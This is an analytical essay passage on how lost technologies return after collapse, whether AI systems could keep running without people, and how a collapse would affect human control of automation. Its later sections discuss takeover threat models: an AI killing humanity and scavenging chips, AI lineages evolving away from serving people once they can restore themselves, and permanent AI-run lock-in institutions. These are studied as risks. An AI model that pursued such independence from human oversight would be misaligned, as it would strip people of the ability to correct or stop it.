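One case can't show that automatic systems generally outlast their supervisors, especially a case in which the central state survived and still had a nuclear rival. Perimeter itself depends on the central state. If Podvig is right that it needs a preliminary command, the system would stay switched off after a peacetime dissolution of the Russian government, because nobody would be left to send that command.

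## Why lost technologies usually come back

Lost technologies usually come back because a collapse rarely destroys everything people need to restore them. Some other society still uses the technology, or the survivors have books and old machines to learn from, and eventually somebody wants it again. Russia could replace the early-warning radars it lost in the 1990s because it still had engineers who understood them, and it wanted to because it still had a nuclear rival.

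These recoveries took place when most societies had not collapsed. It is much harder to say whether industry would also return after a global collapse, because there has never been one.

### How a technology returns

A society can recover a lost technology most quickly from a neighbour that never lost it. The neighbour can supply working examples, spare parts and teachers, so tacit knowledge arrives with the equipment. The technology that returns may differ from the old version. Greece, for example, lost Linear B and later regained writing in the form of an alphabet.

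Records and old machines are a less reliable way to recover a technology. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart, and their copy flew in 1947. They could do this because they already had a large aircraft industry, but they still had trouble because Soviet mills rolled metal to different thicknesses. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device for predicting the positions of the sun and moon, didn't help anyone relearn how to make gears because it lay on the seabed for about 2,000 years. By the time divers found it, clockmakers were already making better ones.

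Demand often determines when a technology returns. Britain went without the potter's wheel for three centuries, although people there could presumably have brought a potter across the Channel at any time. Wheel-turned pottery reappeared at about the same time as trading towns, which suggests that a lack of customers had delayed its return more than a lack of knowledge.

Rivalry can suddenly create demand for a neglected technology. Japanese armies used guns heavily in the late sixteenth century, but after the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, its rulers restricted gunmaking and let military firearms stagnate. Japan never lost guns entirely, since farmers kept many of them to protect their crops. The neglect became dangerous when American warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles.

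### Why states can't easily stay behind

Tainter argues that rivalry also limits where collapse can happen, because a society can collapse only in a power vacuum, where no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. When a complex state weakens next to others of similar strength, they absorb its land and people, so the ruler changes without much loss of complexity. The Byzantine Empire, for example, lost territory to its neighbours for centuries without collapsing in his sense.

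Tainter thinks no power vacuums are left, because complex states now cover nearly the whole world. A failing state can expect a neighbour to absorb it or a stronger power to support it. Otherwise its own people have to keep paying for its institutions, however little they get in return. Tainter also considers it irrational for one country to slow its economy to avoid a future collapse, because this would let other states dominate it now. He concludes that the next collapse will be global.

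This seems too strong as a claim about politics, since Somalia had no effective central government for many years after 1991 and no neighbour absorbed it. The argument is stronger for technology, because foreign firms could supply Somali phone companies without anyone conquering the country. Similarly, foreign donors paid for much of Liberia's new grid.

If Tainter is right, weapons and anything else that helps a state fight, tax or trade should return sooner than technologies that only make life pleasant. The pressure to recover lost technologies should also be weakest when all the rival states collapse together, as the Mycenaean palaces did. This may help explain why writing took so long to return to Greece.

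### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which covers both lost and undiscovered technologies. It states that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which corners fill first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

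Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued.

The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't imply that any particular device will return. A society that can fly has the capability whether or not it builds airships. People may also have a capability and not use it. The word "eventually" makes the conjecture nearly impossible to refute, because a believer can always say that a missing capability will come later.

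A local collapse does not threaten the technological completion conjecture, because research continues elsewhere. A global collapse could make the conjecture irrelevant by ending research altogether, though a long interruption would be compatible with it. The conjecture therefore gives a reason to expect lost capabilities to return, but does not indicate whether this would take thirty years or three thousand. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* notes that Bostrom restated the idea in two 2014 works, and its version keeps the condition that development must not cease.

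### Has any technology gone extinct?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, claims that no technology has ever disappeared from the planet. The radio journalist Robert Krulwich thought this was obviously wrong and expected to refute it within half an hour (KUNC, *Tools Never Die Waddaya Mean Never*, 2011). Kelly bet him that every tool, however old, was still being made somewhere in the world (Techdirt, *Do Tools Ever Die Off?*, 2011).

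Krulwich did badly. In *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct*, Kelly quotes him admitting that he had tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Stone Age hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and that people still made all of them. He then asked his listeners for help and settled on three candidates, which Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011) lists:

- radium suppositories
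- the corvus, a plank that Roman crews used to board enemy ships
- the memory device in a 1950s jukebox

Physics Today reports that Kelly won this challenge too. The blog post *Technologies Don't Die* (2011) says that the challengers found only trivial examples.

Whether Kelly's claim holds depends on what counts as the same technology. Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon, is a better counterexample than any of those three, because nobody today knows the recipe. Armies still have flamethrowers, so the technology survives if it is defined as "a weapon that sprays burning liquid", but not if it is defined as the Byzantine mixture. In 2006 Kelly made an earlier version of the claim, quoted in CogDogBlog's *Not One Tech Extinction* (2011), that supposedly extinct technologies "still survive in some fashion". It is hard to see what could count as evidence against that version.

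The bet's examples were also a biased sample, because listeners could nominate only technologies they had heard of, which must have left some record. A Stone Age technique for working hides that died out with the last band to use it could not have been nominated.

Even if Kelly is right, a technology that survives somewhere may be far from part of ordinary life. People still make Stone Age hammers, but according to Techdirt most of them are hobbyists. They depend on a rich society for free time and instructions. Britain went three centuries without the potter's wheel, but Kelly would not count the wheel as extinct, because potters abroad went on using it. His claim is good evidence that societies could nearly always relearn a lost technology from their neighbours, but not of what would happen if there were no neighbours.

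### Could survivors rebuild after a global collapse?

Bostrom points out that every past collapse was local, so other advanced societies could carry on. He still finds it hard to think of a plausible global collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

Several other writers agree with him. In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people would lead directly to extinction, and thought it unlikely in all three cases. The worst would still leave about 800,000 survivors, who could live on stored food while they learned to farm. Her argument is only about survival, though, and survivors who can farm would still be a long way from having an industrial economy. Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), also expects that humanity would probably recover.

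Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that rebuilding civilisation would be easier than building it was the first time. Civilisation has developed independently at least seven times. Survivors of a collapse would start with domesticated crops and animals and cities full of refined metal, and it is much easier to reforge an old iron railing than to smelt iron from ore. He thinks they could get coal from abandoned mines more easily than eighteenth-century miners could.

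In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with the natural resources we have now, but below 90% if we have used up the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. He presents this as an intuitive judgement. A firmer estimate would be hard to make because there has never been a global collapse to learn from.

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding from scratch, worries about fuel. His 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes* argues that an industrial revolution without coal would be, at the very least, very difficult. Industrial societies have already burned much of the fuel that was easiest to dig up, and much of what remains can't be reached without machinery. Deep mines fill with water, for example, and early steam engines were used to pump it out. Dartnell considers charcoal the most promising substitute and notes that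 Brazil still makes some of its iron with it.

Charcoal could fuel ironmaking on the scale of early industrial Britain, but today's steel output would require vast areas of woodland. If a tonne of iron needs 0.8 tonnes of charcoal, a tonne of charcoal needs five tonnes of wood, and a hectare of managed woodland grows four tonnes of wood a year, then each hectare can support one tonne of iron a year. Britain made roughly 200,000 tonnes around 1800, which would have taken 2,000 square kilometres of woodland, or less than 1% of the island. Less efficient furnaces might have needed three times as much. Today's steel output of about 1.9 billion tonnes a year would take an area equal to nearly half the world's forests, not counting wood for heating or brickmaking.

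A shortage of coal probably wouldn't prevent an early iron industry, though it could keep that industry small for a long time. A shortage of ore would be less of a problem, because survivors could salvage metal from the ruins but couldn't reuse burned coal. Survivors would find it hard, though, to recover the metals that are spread thinly through electronics.

John Michael Greer's *How Civilizations Fall* (2005) suggests another way depletion could matter. Greer models a society that no longer produces enough to maintain its buildings, machines and institutions. As some of these decay, there is less to maintain, so the decline can stop if resources are still plentiful. A society that has already used up essential resources risks a decline that feeds on itself, because production falls along with the need for maintenance. The mechanism is plausible, but Greer published the paper online after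 failing to find a peer-reviewed journal willing to consider it, and the paper gives no estimate of how likely this outcome is today.

Ord's seven civilisations are good evidence that people would return to farming and cities. They say less about industry, since the Industrial Revolution began only once. Other regions might have industrialised later without any help, but British methods reached them first. On balance, I'd expect — no historical count can settle it — 

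that industry would return too, but much less surely than farming.

Even if civilisation is likely to recover from any one collapse, it is less likely to recover from every collapse in a long series. With a 95% chance of recovery each time, the chance of recovering every time falls below half after 14 collapses. With a 90% chance, it does so after seven. Bostrom doubts that the cycle of collapse and recovery could go on for ever. Its cause would have to destroy every rebuilt civilisation, including those that saw it coming, without ever killing everybody.

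### A simulation of collapse and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for human civilisation, each in 200 runs of 1,000 years. It measures the share of time for which civilisation is active, mainly to estimate how often distant observers could detect one like ours.

The model tracks a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R. In each active year,

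T rises by r, and R falls by δ

A collapse happens when R reaches zero, or at random with a yearly probability h. It has two immediate effects:

T becomes c × T, and R becomes 0

where c is the proportion of technology that survives. Nothing then changes for a fixed number of years, after which

R becomes f × R₀

where R₀ is the original stock and f is the proportion restored. Growth then starts again.

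Civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. Two scenarios never collapsed, a third avoided collapse in about two-thirds of runs, and the other seven collapsed in every run. But Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery are not based on observation. They chose them to fit the story behind each scenario, and for scenarios without random disasters, a few lines of arithmetic give almost the same answers as the simulation:

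| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Years inactive | Stock restored | Time active, by hand | Time active, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 86% | 87% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 93% | 91% |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Living with the Land, for example, the stock of 600 units shrinks by 2.5 units a year, so it lasts 240 years. After that, each century of inactivity restores 60 units, enough for another 24 years.

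The simulation can't show whether civilisation would recover, because its third equation guarantees recovery after every collapse. The model also counts years as "active" even when technology is far below its starting level. In Living with the Land, T starts at 1 and reaches 2.44 before the first collapse removes 80% of it. Each later active period adds only about 0.14 before the next collapse removes 80% again, so T eventually peaks at about 0.18 in each cycle, less than a fifth of its starting level.

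Blanco and colleagues find that the proportion of resources restored and the rate of depletion usually matter most, and that the proportion of technology that survives has a negligible effect. Surviving technology matters so little because technology (T) affects nothing else in their equations, so in their model a society that kept all its engineers would recover no faster than one that lost them. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would let technology affect the supply of resources.

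They also suggest ways to help survivors, such as seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, but point out that survivors would have to find these collections and work out how to use them. As with Fogbank, written records might not be enough.

### Long collapses and permanent ones

A collapse can last for centuries without being permanent. In *Long-term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues distinguish a catastrophe that changes civilisation's course from one that ends it, since survivors might later rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki develop this distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), calling a collapse irreversible only if people have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, even one with different institutions or technologies from ours.

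They argue that failure to recover by some date doesn't show that a collapse is permanent. Someone who visited the Mesopotamian plain in 1500 might have concluded that its cities would never return, but they did. Showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining what would keep preventing recovery, such as a lack of usable fuel with no substitute.

The same paper warns against judging a policy by the recovery rate alone. If 90 out of 100 possible collapses would end in recovery, a policy that prevented 50 of those 90 would lower the recovery rate from 90% to 80% without causing any more permanent losses.

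### What this means for AI

A collapse would probably delay AI rather than remove it for good, because the knowledge is much easier to preserve than the industry. Researchers have published the main methods, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's language models. Much of this literature exists only on computers, which might fail, but printed textbooks also explain the basic ideas.

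Survivors would also know that AI works. Neural networks fell out of favour more than once in the twentieth century, partly because nobody knew how much better very large ones would be. People who had grown up with AI, or heard about it from their grandparents, would not have that doubt. Their confidence would make rebuilding AI easier to fund, as with nuclear weapons.

Computer chips are the main obstacle to recovery. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build, using parts from suppliers in many countries. Chipmaking also needs many customers to share the cost. A $20 billion factory costs $2.50 per person in a world of 8 billion, but $2,000 per person in a surviving society of 10 million.

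Knowing the methods would not make up for having poor chips. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. If a rebuilt industry had 10,000 processors of roughly mid-1990s quality, each doing 100 million calculations a second, the same training would take about 10,000 years. Even if better methods cut the work a hundredfold, it would take a century.

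Apart from any systems that kept running through the collapse, how long AI took to return would depend mainly on how much industry survived. If a collapse spared the main chipmaking countries, AI research would continue there and the rest of the world could import the results. If it destroyed the leading factories but left other industrial countries intact, their engineers might need a decade or two to replace them, and rivalry would give their governments a strong reason to fund the rebuilding. After a worldwide return to farming, the delay could last centuries. It took roughly 250 years to get from Watt's steam engine to GPT-3, and although survivors would know what was possible, they would have less easily mined coal.

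## Whether AI systems could keep running through a collapse

Today's AI systems would probably stop within days of a general collapse, because they run on electricity that people generate and deliver. Someone with solar panels could keep a few systems running, but the chips would fail one by one and nobody could make new ones. That could change if AI and robots learn to run power stations, mines and chip factories without human labour. Forecasts of when this will happen range from within five years to never.

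### What a running AI system needs

A large AI system runs on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of its calculations. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), a study of how to predict GPU failures, notes that GPUs also need network links, power and cooling. Technicians have to repair the machines, and factories have to supply spare parts and new chips.

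Power would usually fail first. Power stations need fuel and crews, and grid operators have to match supply to demand minute by minute. Data centres typically have batteries that last minutes and diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or a few days. A generator gets about 3.7 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so a 100-megawatt data centre would burn some 27,000 litres an hour, or about twenty tanker loads a day. In a breakdown like Cuba's, where farmers can't fuel their tractors, the data centre's operator would struggle to get even one load a day.

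Cooling depends on the same electricity, and often on a town's water supply. Without cooling, a hall full of busy chips overheats within minutes, and the chips slow down or shut off.

A small system would be easier to keep going. One AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws a kilowatt or more. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about 14 panels and a large battery. A server with eight chips would need over a hundred panels. This is far more than a household in Yemen could afford, but an army or a rich landowner might be able to buy that many.

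Long-distance networks would mostly fail soon after the grid, because telephone exchanges and mobile masts also rely on batteries and generators for backup power. This would cut off most users, who reach AI over the internet, but a model could still serve people in the same building.

Inside the data centre, individual network links rarely fail. At Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed in a month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, a link would last about 146 years on average, but a cluster with 100,000 such links would have a failure every 13 hours on average. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for passing data between AI chips, cites a more pessimistic estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure in less than half an hour.

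Such failures matter most in training, when thousands of chips work on one calculation and a single fault can stop them all. Meta recorded 466 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models, about one every three hours, and *AIReSim* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78% of them. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run, often only those in one server, and if that server breaks, copies on other servers keep running. A collapse would therefore end the training of large new models well before people lost the use of existing ones.

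Technicians would leave once nobody paid or fed them. AI already does part of their work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faulty machines in Google's data centres. The system reduced downtime by 18.3% on machines with GPUs and 16.1% on those with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. But somebody still has to replace the faulty part.

AI systems also need a supply of replacement parts to keep running. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and the vendor had to repair many of the faults. At those rates, only 54–78% of the machines would still work after a year without repairs.

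The supply of new chips might stop on the first day of a collapse, but this loss would take the longest to matter because the survivors would be using existing chips.

### How fast the chips would fail

Suppose a working chip has the same chance of failing each year, whatever its age. If N₀ chips work at the start and their average life is L years, the number that still work after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−t/L)

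| Years without new chips | Still working if L = 6 | Still working if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% |
| 5 | 43% | 78% |
| 10 | 19% | 61% |
| 20 | 4% | 37% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 14% |

Even with the shorter life, about 36,000 of a million chips would still work after 20 years, enough to fill 4,500 eight-chip servers. So chip failures alone would not stop people from using AI within a generation.

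The value of L is disputed. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. Others say decades, and add that an owner who could not buy replacements would keep the chips cool, clean and lightly loaded.

Failure records support the shorter figure less than they seem to, because many recorded failures leave the chip usable. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes at current rates. This implies that each GPU runs for about 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, between failures, but a failure here is anything that interrupts the work. Memory errors made up 38.9% of the failures in one set of large clusters at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and a restart clears some of these. Companies also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity,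 a reason that would not apply after a collapse.

Some evidence also suggests that chips would not last very long. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that studies of hardware in use find failure rates well above the manufacturers' figures. Newer chips are not necessarily more durable either. According to figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, memory errors are about three times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

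Both sides could be right if one means the chip and the other means the whole machine. Suppose that a chip lasts 20 years on average, its power supply ten and its cooling pump eight, and that the machine stops when any of them fails. The failure rates add up:

1/20 + 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.275 a year

The machine then lasts only 3.6 years on average, and about 6% of the machines still work after ten years. But if people move good parts from broken machines into others, the number of working machines is limited only by the scarcest part, the pump. About 29% of the pumps still work after ten years, so about 29% of the machines could too. The part lifetimes in this example are invented, but they suggest that having a few people to swap parts could matter more than the exact value of L.

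None of this matters to an owner without electricity. In most places the grid would fail years before the chips did.

### Self-sufficient AI

AI systems could avoid this decline only by making their own replacements. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes watching for the point when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. If everybody died of a plague, self-sufficient AI would keep the power stations running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz and turn it into more chips. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

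Maintaining a stock of N chips with an average life of L years would take about N/L replacements a year. A million chips with a six-year life would need about 167,000. If a robot workshop could make only 1,000 a year, the stock would eventually shrink to about 6,000.

Today's AI systems are far from being able to keep running without people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the present AI population, though nobody has mapped the whole chain of mines, factories and power stations. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can just barely produce something without people. Farming has not reached adequacy, because output would fall to zero if nobody could do any farm work, however many combine harvesters there were. She thinks AI research could reach adequacy within a couple of years, and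 that AI systems would overtake human researchers some years later. On her account, these much more capable systems would then quickly learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking.

Cotra discussed the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI has less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

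Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their control software is poor, and software can improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee says one company's delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots still haven't spread that widely, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits.

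Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 14 and a billion after 17. Lee accepts that production would be fairly predictable once it started growing quickly, and he allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. They disagree more about whether today's robots count as the start of the trend than about the speed of manufacturing. Frequent breakdowns could still make the forecast wrong, since a million robots that each needed a repair every week would need 52 million repairs a year.

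They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everybody in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these specialists' work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. Fogbank gives some support to both views. Its makers could not have taught an AI about an impurity they had overlooked, but their successors eventually worked it out. A chip factory has many more processes that could go wrong in this way.

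Lee's argument about profit seems the strongest reason to doubt the ten-year forecast. He thinks the cheapest arrangement for most jobs will be a specialised robot that does 95–99% of the work and a person who does the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or fixing it. A firm that has cut its human labour by 99% has little to gain from removing the last 1%. In a collapse, though, production can't continue unless someone or something does that last 1%. Cotra and Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion, answer that AI companies need far more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make, so there is a lot of money in automating chip factories. Their answer is convincing for chip factories but less so for the Chilean mine in Lee's example, or for the crawl spaces where somebody has to connect cables.

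Cotra also thinks AI far more intelligent than people might design tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, instead of needing humanoid robots. Lee doesn't rule this out but expects the technology to take decades.

### What if everybody died at once?

AI Impacts uses the same dependence to argue that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would also be killing itself. The AI might believe it could run a power grid and make chips, but it could not be sure without trying, and humans would notice an AI practising chipmaking more easily than one lying about its goals. The argument depends on the AI caring about its own future. A system without long-term goals might not be deterred, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

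Critics reply that AI would not have to rebuild the whole chip industry straight away. An AI that ran on one chip and a solar panel, with a couple of remote-controlled robots, could scavenge more chips and panels from empty buildings. Over the following decades it could build simple factories that would be too slow to be profitable in a human economy. The table above gives this some support, because if L is 20 years, more than a third of the chips would still work after 20 years.

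But the reply depends on AI that is as capable as a brilliant engineer and runs on a single chip, and on robots that can repair one another. Without both, the stock of chips would only delay the point when the AI systems stop running.

### AI that can partly repair itself

AI could become able to recover from some failures by itself long before it could make its own chips. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether such AI would still have a reason to benefit people. It treats a family of AI models as a lineage that competes with others to be copied. Members of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. People may then restore them, or they may restore themselves.

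Each copy can either put all its resources into making more copies or spend a fraction c of them on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. A generation of AI is one cycle of training and use, and lasts from a few months to a year. In each generation:

- With probability p there is a shared failure. Each copy then leaves h_A copies through its own efforts, and those that people restore leave h_H more.
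- Otherwise, a self-directed copy leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c).

Take the case in which people restore all the aligned copies and no others, and give no rewards in normal times. If a share f of a lineage is aligned, its expected growth is

p ln(h_A + f·h_H) + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − f·c)]

The first part rises with f because people restore more of the lineage after a failure. The second part falls because helping people uses up resources. If f starts at zero, raising it a little increases growth only if

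h_A/h_H < p/((1 − p)c)

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% penalty for helping, a lineage gains nothing by helping people once it can restore itself about a fifth as well as they could restore it. Lineages in the model don't have to plan this, because those that help leave fewer copies.

Lo and Zhao describe two ways to cross the threshold. A lineage may invest in its own repairs if they protect it using fewer resources than serving humans does. Or the AI population may grow until people, whose capacity for repairs is limited, can do too little for each lineage. A collapse could have the same effect by reducing how much people can repair. If a lineage's ratio of self-restoration to human restoration were 0.12, and the collapse halved what people could restore, the ratio would rise to 0.24.

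This would take a long time to matter, because the favoured behaviour spreads slowly. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, the median time to get close to it was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. They assume that copies in the same lineage choose their behaviour independently, which is doubtful if the copies coordinate. They regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

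A lineage can cross this threshold and still be unable to survive without people. For that, its growth without any human help has to be positive:

p ln h_A + (1 − p) ln m > 0

In one of their examples, failures occur in 5% of generations and a self-directed lineage grows by half in each of the others, so m is 1.5. The lineage could keep growing even if only one copy in about 2,200 survived each failure. But that growth rate is far too high for a collapse, because growing by half requires new chips and electricity. If chips last six years on average and nobody replaces them, m is about 0.85 a year. The lineage then shrinks even in years without a failure, however good it is at restarting its software.

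The other extreme is AI that cannot restore itself at all (h_A = 0). Lo and Zhao prove that such AI cannot drive the human population to zero. If it harms people, fewer of them are left to restore it after the next failure, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. If human help stopped completely, the next shared failure would wipe the AI out. With a 2% chance of shared failure in each AI generation and 50 AI generations per human generation, the chance of such a failure within one human generation is at least 64%.

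The proof needs several assumptions:

- People's capacity to restore AI falls towards zero as their numbers do.
- There is a limit to how much harm AI can do in a generation, however much of it there is.
- The human population would grow if there were no AI.
- AI can't restore itself even slightly.

The result rules out a decline towards zero, but the model omits the minimum size below which real populations cannot recover. The model also makes harm grow gradually with the amount of AI, so it is a poor guide to a sudden attack such as an engineered plague.

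The outcome is less certain when AI can restore itself well enough to grow without people. Humans reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of one set of 1,000 simulated histories, which differed only in when the shared failures happened. Early failures helped people because they held back the AI population while human numbers and repair capacity were still growing.

### An institution that might never collapse

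Self-sufficient AI could also prevent some collapses. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for at least millions of years, but doesn't claim that anybody will build one. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It uses "lock-in" to mean a large and lasting drop in uncertainty about how the future will turn out, which is broader than the cost of switching.

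The institution would first need to preserve its goals exactly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing them in AI systems that know the founders' intentions in detail and can judge new cases. Computers can protect this information by keeping several copies and using the version held by the majority. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of corruption in some period, the majority of three copies would be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Engineers have more efficient methods based on the same principle. Keeping copies on different continents would protect against fires and earthquakes that could destroy every copy in one building.

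AI would also do every job that the institution needed to survive, so there would be no human staff who could rebel, leave or die without successors. By contrast, Ukraine's president had to rely on a general's loyalty to block a launch, and Russia's radar officers went unpaid for months. The institution's AI systems might still change their goals as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could reset them regularly to a tested version, have other systems supervise them, and put important decisions to many copies that had learned the facts in different ways. In an extreme case, it could stop research in philosophy and technology so that no new questions arose.

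Finally, the institution would need to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power over the whole world. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and machines with nuclear power or several years of stored energy would need neither.

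Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future this century. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is only about 37%. The institution would have to be considerably tougher than present-day humanity to be likely to last that long, and they expect it to be.

They consider the arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid, but are less sure about keeping an AI's goals stable. They are most confident about timescales of millions of years on Earth, because an institution that wanted only to stay the same could give up growth and new technology.

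For a collapse to be practically impossible under this argument, all of the following would have to be true:

- AI and robots can do all the physical work that keeps the institution going, including mining, power generation and chipmaking. Perfect copies of software are useless without working machines.
- No single event can destroy or disable all the sites from which the institution could rebuild.
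- The AI systems keep their original goals, or others reliably notice when they don't.
- Nobody outside the institution can ever gather enough power to overthrow it.
- The institution wants to continue, and nothing in its goals tells it to stop.
- It never runs out of energy or essential materials.

Lee's doubts apply to the first of these conditions. If some of the work still needed people, a breakdown among them could stop the whole system.

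Because the institution would have to dominate the whole world, nobody outside could repair it if it failed. In past breakdowns, by contrast, neighbours or foreign donors often restored what a society had lost.

AI systems might also be easier to break by hacking. Cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about outside threats, because one successful hack could do worldwide damage if power were sufficiently centralised. Spreading copies around the world would not protect against this if they all ran the same flawed software.

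## What a collapse would do to human control of automated systems

A collapse could return decisions to people only if the AI systems making those decisions need human labour to keep running. AI that could maintain itself would probably survive, while the people who might have restrained it would be poorer and less organised. A collapse would also endanger any control people still had, because they exercise it through staff, records and chains of command.

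Human control here means people's practical ability to direct, correct or switch off a system, not their legal right to do so. A finance minister might have the legal right to switch off the AI that runs a country's payments, but be unable to do so in practice because nobody could buy food the next day.

### Why people may be unable to stop using AI

People could end up in the minister's position without any AI seizing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how competition could bring this about. Firms that let AI make decisions outpace firms that wait for human managers, so the rest have to follow. AI-run businesses then work too fast for people to keep up, and each firm needs more AI to deal with the others. People who no longer do the work lose the skills to take it back. Eventually a country cannot separate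 its infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, which the paper calls "irreversible entanglement". The armed forces face the same pressure, because an army that gave up AI would be no match for one that kept it.

In this account, people can still shut automated systems down, but doing so would cause more and more harm as time passes. A war or plague that caused a collapse could therefore shut down systems that no government had dared to turn off, and people would suffer the harm without having chosen it.

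Entanglement explains why people would keep using AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why their institutions might stop serving them. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, but it would have much less reason to do so if its revenue came from AI companies instead.

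Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Collapse has therefore been a crude last check on institutions that neglect people. AI that replaced workers, officials and soldiers could remove this check, because institutions would no longer need people to function.

The loss of human influence to AI could be effectively irreversible, but this seems true only if AI also takes over its own upkeep. As long as power stations and chip factories need human workers, those workers can strike, though they might have to organise in many countries at once.

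Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a narrower kind of irreversibility from a model of how an organisation assigns tasks. It gives a task to AI when

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < human's cost + λ × human's risk

where λ measures how much the organisation cares about risk. Suppose a worker costs $200 a day and the risk of human error counts as another $20, while AI costs $60 and its risk counts as $90. AI wins by $150 to $220. If the human side stays at $220 and the AI side never rises, the organisation never has a reason to switch back.

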